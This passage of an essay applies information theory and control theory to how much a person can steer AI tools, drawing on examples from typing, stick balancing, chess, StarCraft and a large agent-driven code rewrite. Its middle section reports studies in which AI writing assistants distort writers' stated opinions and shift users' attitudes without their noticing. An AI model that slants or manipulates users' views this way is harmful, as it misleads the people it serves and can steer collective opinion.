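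Stricter standards require more bits because fewer stories meet them. Qin and Zhang had one model regenerate 64 short children's stories from summaries and another judge whether each result kept the characters, the conflict, the main events and the ending. Each added requirement increased the number of bits. An exact copy took 445.5 bits per story. A version with the same plot took 292.1 bits if the sender tried one summary, and 127.5 if it tried 64 summaries and kept the shortest that worked. A person could save bits in the same way by trying 64 briefs, but this would take more time.

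These numbers do not measure how many bits a user needs to steer a tool, because Qin and Zhang treat the question or task description as known to both sides and do not count its bits. For a person with a tool, describing the task may be most of the work. And someone who asks a question because she does not know the answer cannot supply the missing 6.17 bits. The experiments do show that nobody has to tell a tool what it can look up or check for itself. In an extreme case that Qin and Zhang describe, a tool with unlimited computing time needs no further bits because it can generate candidates until one passes the stated test, so whoever wrote the test has done all the steering.

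### A bad predictor and a good one

Qin and Zhang also measured 100 chess games from an online server. Each move took 9.828 bits when a small language model predicted the moves as plain text, and 6.545 bits when they limited the model to legal moves. They count the difference, 3.283 bits, as the gain from the list of legal moves.

They do not compare this with having no model at all. A chess position typically offers about thirty legal moves, so a tool that treated them all as equally likely would need about 5 bits a move. The list of legal moves helped a great deal, but the language model undid part of the benefit. It gave the moves that people actually played less probability than choosing at random would have, which added about 1.5 bits a move, or some 90 bits over an average game.

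The number of bits a person needs to select a text depends on how well the predictor fits that person. A predictor that favours common phrases helps people who want to write them, but someone who wants to write text to which it assigns a low probability might do better with a plain alphabetical menu.

The same dependence affects the figure of ten bits itself, because Zheng and Meister relied on Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character. Qin and Zhang report 0.742 bits per byte for a passage of Wikipedia, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. Here is the same typist, at ten keystrokes a second, with four predictors:

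| Predictor | Bits per character | Typist's rate in bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| None (26 equally likely letters) | 4.7 | 47 |
| Dasher's letter-counting model | about 2 | about 20 |
| People guessing, in Shannon's study | about 1 | about 10 |
| Small language model used by Qin and Zhang | 0.742 | 7.4 |

The last figure is rough, because the model may have been trained on those articles and a manuscript differs from an encyclopaedia. A larger model would probably lower it further. In every row, the typist presses the same keys at the same speed, and every letter on the page is the one she meant. Her control is the same at 47 bits a second as at 7.4, so we can't judge control from a bit rate unless we also know which predictor was used.

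In neuroscience, the natural predictor for measuring what a typist's brain has to process is the typist's own knowledge of English, since typists rely on it. When someone directs a tool, the tool's predictor determines how much information she has to add, and it may be better or worse than her own.

Better prediction alone would not help the typist much. If a perfect interface let her specify ten bits a second with the small model, she would write about 160 words a minute instead of 120. Very large savings, like the parent's, require a person who will accept many different results.

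### The ceiling view's answer

A defender of the ceiling view can accept this arithmetic and still point out that thirty bits distinguish at most 2^30, or about a billion, petitions. With a given tool in a given state, 30-bit briefs can therefore select only a tiny fraction of the roughly 2^5000 possible petitions.

Unusual requests take more bits to specify, one more for each halving of their probability. If the parent wants the council to remove the swings because they frighten the ducks, and the tool assigns that a thousandth of the probability of a request to mend them, she needs about 10 more bits, or one more second. A hundred independent requests that unusual would add about 1,000 bits and take more than a minute and a half. The total grows with each unusual choice, so a poet who cares about every word still has to supply bits for each one.

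The more serious part of the answer is that she might care about some of the 4,970 bits she left to the tool and fail to notice them. The rich-options reply treats those bits as differences she does not care about.

Dasher's language model makes correct spellings easy to select, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that look right. In one dictation passage that MacKay published, the only errors he could find were the missing words "with her", and the sentence reads well without them.

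### Whoever composes the options

The ceiling view's answer would matter little if writers corrected whatever they disliked in a draft. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* by varying how much the writer supplied. In their main study, 1,501 British adults expressed opinions on political proposals in three forms: a rating of agreement from 0 to 100, a few bullet points, and a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from one of these, and the writer edited it until it reflected her opinion. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers defined distortion as the difference between how a writer came across in the AI paragraph and in her own.

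A rating from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits, and a 100-word paragraph carries about 500. On 100-point scales, the distortion averaged 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. With the full paragraph, it averaged 6.0 when the researchers asked the model to improve the text and 4.8 when they asked for a rewrite. Supplying about seventy times as many bits therefore reduced the distortion by only about half, so a tool evidently may not use every bit it is given.

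Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were small. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They may have been right, since people don't always manage to say what they think. But the AI paragraphs also made them look 4.5 points more extreme, which most of them had said they did not want. In a follow-up with new writers, explicit warnings about distortion didn't change how often people edited or which version they preferred. A 113-word instruction to the model to preserve the writer's stance had no reliable effect either. When the researchers generated several drafts and used trained models to pick the most faithful one, the added extremity fell by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI text in 49% of cases instead of 59%.

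The writers could have edited for as long as they liked, and mostly chose not to. The ceiling view is right that the tool fills in what the user leaves open, but a low bit rate doesn't explain why users accept the result. That looks more like a lapse of attention or judgment. Röttger and colleagues caution that people might check more carefully when more is at stake, and they tested only political writing, with models from 2025.

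Suggestions can also change what the writer thinks. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. People whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side as people who wrote without help, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with that side.

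Later work supports this finding. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them before or after the task did not reduce the shift. The same suggestions had less influence when shown as static text, so part of the effect comes from writing with them, not just reading them.

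*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. People often read a suggestion before they had worked out what they wanted to say, then elaborated on it. They still felt in full control because they could, in principle, edit everything.

Other results are mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reviews a study in which students wrote peer reviews in German with an AI assistant. Their texts showed no gender bias, but the assistant's suggestions had no significant bias to pass on. More tellingly, the paper cites Baumler and Daumé III, who found that stories kept their stereotypes even when the model suggested single words that went against them. Writers' own habits can apparently outweigh a one-word suggestion. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people selected personality traits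 for men and women after seeing an AI's recommendations, which could amplify or reverse their stereotypes when slanted. Perhaps suggestions have more influence when people pick traits than when they compose a story, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

A slant in one model also reaches everyone who uses it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) estimates such slants topic by topic, both for social media posts that models draft and for posts that people write and models improve. A thousand users may each choose 30 bits independently, but one company's training choices influence the thousands of bits they all leave to the model.

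These findings also show a problem with the formula. If a writer adopts the tool's opinion while using it, the set of results she accepts grows to include what the tool would have written anyway. Her description length falls, so the tool appears to serve her more efficiently. Röttger and colleagues could detect the distortion only because they had every writer compose her own paragraph first. Someone who starts from the tool's draft has no paragraph of her own to compare it with.

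## Balancing a stick: when a slow controller loses control

Unlike a petition, which stays as it is while its writer thinks, a stick balanced on a fingertip keeps tipping, and anyone who corrects it too slowly will drop it. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and other systems on course, has results showing that an information rate is a true limit for tasks like this. These results are the best support for the ceiling view.

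### Variety and feedback

The oldest of these results is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Suppose the wind can push a boat onto any of eight headings, and the helmsman can leave the rudder alone or turn the boat by one fixed angle. Each response shifts all eight headings equally, so always using the same one still leaves eight possible headings. At best, he can merge the headings in pairs by choosing his response according to the wind, which leaves four possible headings. In bits, the wind introduces 3 bits of variety, the helmsman's choice removes at most 1, and at least 2 remain.

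The law assumes that no single response can deal with several disturbances at once. Many can. The banks of a canal keep a drifting barge in the channel whatever the wind does, without anybody choosing anything. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound that allows for this kind of help:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

X is the state of the system, and C is the state of the controller, which determines the controller's actions. ΔH_open is the largest reduction in the system's entropy that the controller can achieve without measuring the system (open-loop control). ΔH_closed is the reduction it achieves with feedback, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between X and C.

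For example, suppose a night porter has to make sure that a lamp in another room is off. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy is 1 bit. His remote has one button, which toggles the lamp. If he presses it without looking, the lamp's state is as uncertain as before, so ΔH_open is zero. If he looks first, he gains 1 bit and can remove all the uncertainty. If he relies on a colleague who is right 85% of the time, he gains 0.39 bits, and 0.61 bits of uncertainty remain after he acts. But if the remote had an "off" button, he would need no information about the lamp.

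In their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd state the bound as at most one extra bit of entropy reduction for each bit the controller gathers. For a person, only information that affects what she does can count, so the limit is her throughput rather than what her senses take in.

The "off" button is a small example of the rich-options reply, because the manufacturer has built the reduction in uncertainty into the tool. But low entropy does not guarantee success. A porter who misunderstands his instructions and always leaves the lamp on removes the uncertainty just as completely as one who follows them. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control, and say that control requires more.

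### How many bits keep a stick upright

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Touchette and Lloyd's bound concerns a single action. A falling stick keeps creating new uncertainty because small errors in its position grow, so its controller needs a steady supply of information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate. Several groups contributed to the theorem, including Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) extended it to systems with random disturbances.

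The theorem applies to linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect. If an error grows as e^(kt), no controller can keep it within bounds unless it receives more than k/ln 2 bits a second. A system may have several unstable modes, which are independent ways for errors to grow, and their requirements add up:

R > (k₁ + k₂ + …)/ln 2.

A light stick of length l that has all its weight at the top and can fall only left or right has a growth rate of k = √(g/l), where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For a 1-metre stick, k is 3.13 per second, so an error doubles every 0.22 seconds and the controller needs at least about 4.5 bits a second. For a 10-centimetre stick, an error doubles every 0.07 seconds and the minimum is 14.3 bits a second.

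The minimum bit rate is the number of times an error doubles each second. Suppose the controller of the 1-metre stick knows that the error, which combines the stick's angle and speed, lies between one unit to the left and one to the right. After 0.22 seconds, the range has grown to two units either side. One bit, indicating left or right, halves the range, and a hand movement brings what is left back to the centre. If a bit arrives only every 0.3 seconds, the range grows 2.56-fold between bits, so it is still 1.28 times its old width after each halving. After ten bits it is almost twelve times as wide as at the start, and no control strategy can prevent this growth at that bit rate.

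One bit per message is also enough, as long as errors less than double between messages. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves this even for systems that occasionally get a very large random push. In the paper's scheme, the sensor usually reports left or right, but at scheduled times it uses its bit to report whether the error has left the expected range. If it has, the controller stops correcting and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the error again.

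A controller with a bit rate just above the minimum keeps errors bounded, but they can still be large. If errors grow by a factor a between messages, and random pushes add at most B, the worst error under the one-bit scheme settles at B/(1 − a/2). For the 1-metre stick, the worst error is twenty times B at 4.9 bits a second and four times B at 7.7. So extra bits give more control in this task, as the ceiling view requires.

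A laboratory experiment supports the arithmetic. In *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019) used propellers to balance an 18-centimetre plywood pendulum whose growth rate set a minimum of 10.56 bits a second. Their sensor sent a message only when the error in the controller's estimate reached a threshold. When delays were at most 6 milliseconds, messages containing 8.66 bits a second kept the pendulum up. This is consistent with the theorem because the minimum covers both content and timing, and each message's arrival time also carried information about the error. With unpredictable delays of up to 15 milliseconds, the timing was less informative and each message needed 7 bits instead of 1. People can also convey information through timing, as the single-button Dasher user did by choosing when to press.

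The theorem has assumptions that a real task may not meet. A stick's motion is approximately linear only while it leans slightly, and Khojasteh and colleagues kept theirs within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, of upright. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes holding a nonlinear system near one point and recovering it from anywhere as fundamentally different problems. The simple formula also assumes that the controller has an accurate model of how the system behaves. Without one, finding the minimum rate is generally a difficult problem, according to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014).

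A high average information rate may not be enough either. If someone looks away from the 1-metre stick for a second, an error grows 23-fold, and if the stick falls in that time, faster corrections afterwards can't save it. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, derived separate conditions for controllers whose information rate varies.

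Ordinary sticks need more bits than the idealised one. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, treat a uniform stick as equivalent to a weight at two-thirds of its length, so it falls faster. A stick on a fingertip can also fall forwards or backwards as well as sideways, which doubles the number of unstable modes. The minimum rates, in bits a second, are then:

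| Length | Weight at the top, one plane | Uniform stick, one plane | Uniform stick, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4.5 | 5.5 | 11.1 |
| 50 cm | 6.4 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| 10 cm | 14.3 | 17.5 | 35.0 |

People can balance a metre-long stick on a fingertip. If the linear model is roughly right, their movements must carry at least 11 bits of information a second about the stick. That is within the margin of error of Zheng and Meister's figure of ten, but keeping a half-metre stick up for long must take well over ten. This supports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's view that the information rate of movement control can exceed that of deliberate choice.

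### Too few bits or slow reactions?

Everyone finds short sticks harder than long ones, and it is tempting to blame the bit rate. At exactly ten bits a second, the shortest uniform stick a person could balance in one plane would be about 31 centimetres. But slow reactions lead to almost the same prediction. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the shortest length for a simple controller that responds to the stick's angle and speed after a delay τ:

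L = (3/4)gτ².

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, L is 29 centimetres. So if someone keeps dropping a 25-centimetre stick, we can't tell from that alone whether her bit rate is too low or she responds too late.

An experimenter can separate the two by changing the delay. Kovacs and colleagues had 27 novices balance a stick on a screen by moving a mouse. The equipment added about 122 milliseconds to each person's reaction time, and the experimenters added more in steps of 50 milliseconds. The shortest stick that people could balance grew with the square of the total delay, so doubling the delay quadrupled the length. Delaying the screen's response does not reduce the number of different movements a hand can make in a second. It might reduce the rate indirectly, if people wait to see the effect of one correction before making the next, but the delay would still be the cause.

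In theory, the two limits are distinct. Kostina and colleagues' result still holds when every message arrives late by the same amount, so a constant delay does not raise the minimum number of bits. It does make the controller's information out of date, which magnifies mistakes. Leong and Doyle show that, for at least one frequency, the controller must amplify errors in what the person sees by a factor of e^(kτ) or more. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, that factor is about 2.6 for a light 1-metre stick and about 20 for a 10-centimetre one.

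Their model also accounts for where people look. If a person sees only the midpoint of the light stick instead of its top, the minimum amplification rises almost sixfold, even though her bit rate and delay stay the same. Readers can try this with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks the view of its tip.

Prediction can compensate for some of the delay. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* gives the example of top table tennis players, who complete a forehand swing in less than 200 milliseconds. Visual feedback takes about 160 milliseconds to affect the arm, so they must plan most of the stroke in advance. People balancing sticks seem to rely less on prediction. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) compared models with data from six practised balancers and 25 people with one day's experience, and found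 that simple delayed feedback fitted better than a model that predicted the stick's movement. Prediction cannot make up for too few bits, however, because the data-rate theorem already assumes that the controller has a perfect model of the system, and even then the controller needs information about each random push.

Performance depends on more than delay. In *Balancing with Vibration*, people standing on a vibrating platform balanced a stick for roughly twice as long, although their neural delay was no shorter.

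How well a person balances a stick depends on the stick's speed as well as on the person. In *To react or not to react?* (2014), the same people balanced a fast and a slow virtual stick. They sometimes dropped the fast one but never dropped the slow one. Some participants also kept the mouse still much of the time and made short, separate corrections. When errors grow slowly, a person can wait until one is large enough to be worth correcting.

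### Leaving the fast corrections to something else

People routinely rely on control loops that need no decisions. Leong and Doyle suggest shaking a hand in front of the eyes, then holding the hand still and shaking the head at the same frequency. The hand looks more blurred when the hand is moving. The same eye muscles move the eyes both times, but when the head moves, a reflex driven by the balance organs in the inner ear corrects the gaze with very little delay. Tightrope walkers get similar help from their ankles. According to *Centre of pressure versus centre of mass stabilization strategies*, the ankle's stiffness resists a fall immediately, and slower corrections based on the senses are needed only intermittently.

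When a fast control loop runs inside a slower one, engineers call them the inner loop and the outer loop. An aircraft's autopilot runs an inner loop when it corrects for gusts, and the pilot runs an outer loop by choosing the heading and altitude.

The inner loop still has to satisfy the data-rate theorem. Suppose a motorised trolley keeps a light 10-centimetre stick upright while a person steers the trolley around a room. The trolley's own sensors have to supply at least 14.3 bits a second, none of which come from the person. She only has to correct what still drifts, such as the trolley's position. If that error doubles once a minute, she has to supply at least one bit a minute, which is a six-hundredth of her ten-bit-a-second capacity.

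The relevant comparison is therefore between her throughput and the rate at which the outcomes she cares about diverge when the tool is running and she does nothing, not the speed of the tool's own corrections. A stabiliser that makes a thousand corrections a second may leave her almost nothing to do, while a much slower tool may be impossible to steer if it leaves fast errors uncorrected.

Some errors do not grow exponentially. An autopilot that holds a heading one degree off at 800 kilometres an hour takes the aircraft 14 kilometres off its route in the first hour and another 14 in the second. For steady drift like this, k is zero, and any information rate above zero can keep the error bounded. The pilot needs to check the route occasionally, and how often depends on how far off course she is willing to be.

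This is a strong reply to the ceiling view, but it holds only while the inner loop keeps working. If the trolley's stabiliser fails while the stick is leaning by a tenth of a degree, the stick will lean by about 7 degrees half a second later. The person now needs 14.3 bits a second instead of one bit a minute, and she has had time for perhaps two corrections. Spare throughput while a machine handles the fast errors does not mean she could take over from it.

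### Unknown growth rates and given targets

Anyone can calculate k for a stick from its length, but nobody seems to have measured it for a project run by AI systems or an institution that depends on them. One could start the same project several times with slightly different instructions, leave each copy unattended, and record how quickly the results diverge in ways that someone cares about. One would also have to check whether the differences grow exponentially, level off or shrink. An institution is harder to study because nobody can run it several times from the same starting point.

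The answer could favour either side, depending on how fast errors grow. A person at ten bits a second could in principle contain almost 36,000 independent errors if each doubled once an hour, but only nine if each doubled once a second. These figures leave out the time she needs to notice and understand an error, which could well limit her more than her bit rate when she supervises many coding agents. Running the whole process at half speed would halve k and so help as much as doubling her throughput.

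Even when k is known, the theorem covers only staying close to a target that someone has already chosen. A captain who picks one of eight equally likely ports provides 3 bits of information once, but the crew must keep supplying information for as long as the ship would otherwise drift off course. In the same conditions, the crew needs as many bits to hold a course for the wrong port as for the right one.

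## Chess and StarCraft: players who choose at equal rates and differ in strength

Chess shows that equal throughput does not give equal control. Players take turns, so neither can win by acting more often. Each move settles about 5 bits, counting all legal moves as equally likely, so two opponents settle almost the same number of bits in a game. A program that always chose the worst legal move would settle as many bits as one that always chose the best.

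### One move per turn

In 1985, the year he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls walking from board to board for more than five hours, which left about ten minutes for each game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which evaluated 200 million moves a second. By 2010, he writes, a $50 program for a home computer could crush most grandmasters.

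The Elo rating system expresses such differences in numbers. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. The best people have ratings a little above 2,800, and the best engines (chess programs) have ratings of roughly 3,600. At a gap of 800 points, the person would score about one point in a hundred games. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing each other, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though not its direction.

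Throughput counts only the move a player finally makes, not the calculation behind it. A defender of the ceiling view might point out that the engine calculates much faster, since it examines millions of moves while a person examines a few, but this speed does not raise its throughput. Chess players often spend minutes on one move, so a quicker way of moving the pieces would not have helped Kasparov against Deep Blue.

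### AlphaStar

StarCraft has no turns, so players can act as often as their hands allow. According to *StarCraft II* (2017), people typically make between 30 and 300 actions a minute, and the number rises with skill. Professionals often exceed 500 in short bursts.

A former semi-professional player, in a discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argues that skill consists in working out the right actions quickly. Weak players need seconds to decide what to do next. If he is right, they act slowly largely because they decide slowly, and faster fingers would not help them much.

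AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, made this a public dispute. In January 2019 it beat professional players. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* notes that it did so under favourable conditions and played only one of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings. Critics objected that its average rate of action was misleading, because in battles it could produce bursts of precise actions that no human could match. DeepMind (2019) then worked with the professional player Dario Wünsch on stricter limits and made the program view the game through a camera that shows only part of the map, as people do.

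The resulting version of AlphaStar, described by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to each observation. It also had to choose in advance when to make the next observation, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to unexpected events.

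Under these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, but it still could not beat the very best, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study its habits, and Vinyals and colleagues did not measure how well it would do against someone who played it repeatedly.

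Earlier StarCraft programs show that speed alone achieves little. The most successful ones used superhuman abilities, such as making tens of thousands of actions a minute or seeing the whole map at once, but according to Vinyals and colleagues, none had beaten even a strong casual player.

AlphaStar's training shows how much the choice of actions can contribute to a player's strength. An early version, trained only to imitate people from recorded games, had an average rating of 3,699 and ranked above 84% of players. The final version, which had also trained for 44 days against copies of itself and other specially trained opponents, had an average rating of about 6,050 across the three races. By the formula that Vinyals and colleagues used to estimate ratings, the early version would beat the final one less than once in 50,000 games. The formula may be unreliable for so large a gap, and the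 two versions may have used different shares of their allowed actions, but a higher speed limit cannot explain the improvement.

Vinyals and colleagues varied the limit on actions in smaller experiments on a single map. A tighter limit made AlphaStar much weaker, so speed does matter in StarCraft. A looser limit also made it weaker. The researchers suggest that the faster agents spent their training perfecting the handling of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. That explanation is about how the program learned, so it is no reason to think that a finished player would get worse if allowed to act faster.

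StarCraft is a less exact test than chess because limiting a player's actions doesn't limit how many bits each action carries. AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible choices at each step, or 86 bits if all were equally likely. Most of those choices are absurd, but Zheng and Meister only assumed their figure of one bit per action for human players. Vinyals and colleagues also say that AlphaStar's actions are hard to compare with a person's, because a computer can precisely carry out quite different actions from one moment to the next.

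Neither kind of limit covers what a player learned before the game. In answers to players' questions, Vinyals and Silver, two of AlphaStar's developers, said that some agents had trained for the equivalent of up to 200 years, or about ten million games. A person who practised ten hours a day would need nearly 500 years to play as much.

### Two amateurs and three computers

In these contests, the program chose its own moves. In freestyle chess, people steer engines and may use any other help they like. The first major freestyle tournament took place online in 2005. Shortly before the final, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

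The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1,685 and just under 1,400, who used three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they finished ahead of the giant Hydra chess machines and faced grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, they would score about one point in 300 games against such opponents. In the final they beat grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and from a colleague rated over 2,600. Some suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the amateurs, but he told ChessBase that he was not.

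Cramton and Stephen explain their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked no more than three candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then investigated different lines, and when one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared several engines' evaluations of it. They knew how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and that an engine of that time could miss a danger or an opportunity beyond its search depth.

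The game that decided the final shows what they contributed. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of practice games between engines, and their sixteenth move came from a correspondence game he had found. By then they had more time left than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds to their clock. On move 23, nearly every engine rated a quiet pawn move highest. They moved their queen instead, because they thought this would force Dobrov to misplace his own. A few moves later, the engine Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but the amateurs won. One game isn't enough to tell whether the pawn move would have won too.

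The game lasted 58 moves, or about 290 bits at 5 bits a move. Each side had an hour plus the added time, so if the amateurs used all of it, their moves carried about 0.065 bits a second. They also chose which lines the engines should examine, but nobody counted the bits in those choices. They complained about lack of time, but they needed that time to understand complicated positions.

Kasparov thought the amateurs won because their skill at directing their computers to look deeply into the right positions outweighed the grandmasters' understanding of chess and other teams' greater computing power. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

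This is a plausible account of the method Cramton and Stephen describe, but a broad conclusion to draw from one tournament. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5, with one win and three draws. They had also prepared their openings extensively, so "weak" describes their unaided play better than their contribution to the team. Their success was probably not just luck, since ChessBase's *Eighth PAL C Freestyle qualifier* reports that Cramton later qualified for the final of another freestyle event.

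Later results were mixed. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in a qualifying tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The same machine came sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who programmed the engine Rybka, won the final, working with his wife Iweta, a chess master and an expert on one of the openings. Rajlich had also won a year earlier, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). So people who knew both chess and engines could apparently still improve on a powerful machine in 2007, though teams also differed in hardware and software, and one final contains few games.

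### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. The federation's world championship is therefore a good test of whether human judgment still adds strength to an engine.

For a long time, human guidance did make chess engines stronger. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) gives an example from his own games. In one well-known position, the engines of the time favoured castling, which would have led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that his opponent could block that endgame completely and draw, so he chose a rook move that led to an endgame he could win. The engines could not search far enough ahead to find the difference. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a move that people and engines had both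 overlooked because it seemed to lose a piece. In each case, Edwards gained the advantage by choosing one good move, and that choice carried about 5 bits, no more than any other move.

Wins have since become rare. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. By 2015, players were drawing between 80% and 90% of games in the top tournaments, according to ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015). Edwards won the 32nd championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He blames the new neural-network engines, which have left people few ways to gain an advantage.

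The next final ended in August 2025, with 126 draws and ten wins in 136 games (Tani 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). All ten wins were credited to opponents of the former champion Dronov because he died during the tournament, and those ten players shared the title. Everyone else still playing had drawn every game, so a player's place in the table depended on whether he had finished his game with Dronov. By August 2026, players had completed 54% of the games in the following final, all of them draws (Tani 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

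The players may still have contributed something. If both sides already play well enough to draw, one of them can find better moves without changing the score, and none of the finals included an engine playing alone for comparison. But whatever judgment the finalists added was not enough for any of them to beat another through play. Kaan, in *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, goes further and claims that players with the best engines draw every game unless someone enters a move wrongly.

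Edwards sees one remaining hope in slow plans that take dozens of moves. In his championship game against Sergey Osipov, he spent 37 moves getting Osipov to advance a black pawn to a particular square. The rest of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules would have made the game a draw before he could finish. He tried a different plan, and the game still ended in a draw.

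### When a person's advice helps

The change from 2005 to 2025 could have happened without people becoming worse at chess. Suppose an engine finds the best move in 60 positions out of 100. Its user notices and corrects half of its mistakes, but she also replaces one in ten of its good moves with a worse one. She corrects 20 moves and spoils 6, so the pair makes 74 good moves. With an engine that finds the best move in 90 positions, the same user corrects 5 moves and spoils 9. The pair then makes 86 good moves, and she would do better to leave the engine alone.

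If all mistakes are equally bad, she helps as long as the engine is right less than five times in six. Her judgment and speed are the same with both engines, but the engines differ in how accurate they are compared with her.

The same tool's advice can also help one person and hurt another. Collins reports in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking* that Kasparov estimated computers had overtaken all but the top 5% of players by 1977, two decades before Deep Blue beat him. During those years, most players would have played better by taking a computer's advice, while the world champion would usually have played better without it.

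However, a player's ability to help an engine depends on how well she recognises its mistakes, not on her overall strength. Cramton and Stephen were much weaker than their engines, but they could still help if they knew which kinds of position the engines misjudged. A user who noticed half of an engine's mistakes and never spoiled a good move would improve the play of any engine that still made mistakes, however poorly she played without it. As engines improve, they make fewer mistakes, and those that remain are probably harder to recognise.

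### Games come with a goal

Chess players do not have to tell an engine what they want, because the rules define winning and the engine is already built to win. A player's contribution can therefore shrink to almost nothing once the engine chooses better moves than she does. But a father who wants his daughter to win a close game against the engine has to tell it so. That instruction takes only a few bits, yet it matters more to him than the engine's skill, because without it a strong engine would beat her quickly.

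Fixed rules and a clear winner also make it much easier to train a tool to judge well. AlphaStar's training gave it a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it could play as many games as its developers could pay for. Nobody can repeat a building project millions of times, and the people who live in the building may disagree about whether it succeeded.

Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade. Correspondence chess may be a fair guide to work with an agreed standard, such as checking whether a set of accounts adds up. It is a worse guide to a divorce in which the client has not decided whether she wants the house or a quick settlement. A lawyer or a machine might be better than she is at getting either one, but would still need to know which she wants.

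## One engineer and fifty coding agents: where supervision runs short

Supervising a coding agent involves telling it what to build and checking whether it did. In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner did both for as many as 64 agents at once. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and is downloaded over 22 million times a month. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory their program no longer needs. Bun kept leaking memory and crashing because programmers forgot to release memory or released it more than once. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days under his supervision.

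Sumner used about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied their corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good. But the new version is evidently in use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

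### Four million bits against sixteen million

Suppose Sumner worked ten hours a day at ten bits a second. Over 11 days he could settle

10 bits/s × 36,000 s/day × 11 days ≈ 4 million bits.

If the old code averages 30 characters a line and carries 1 bit a character, as English does, it holds

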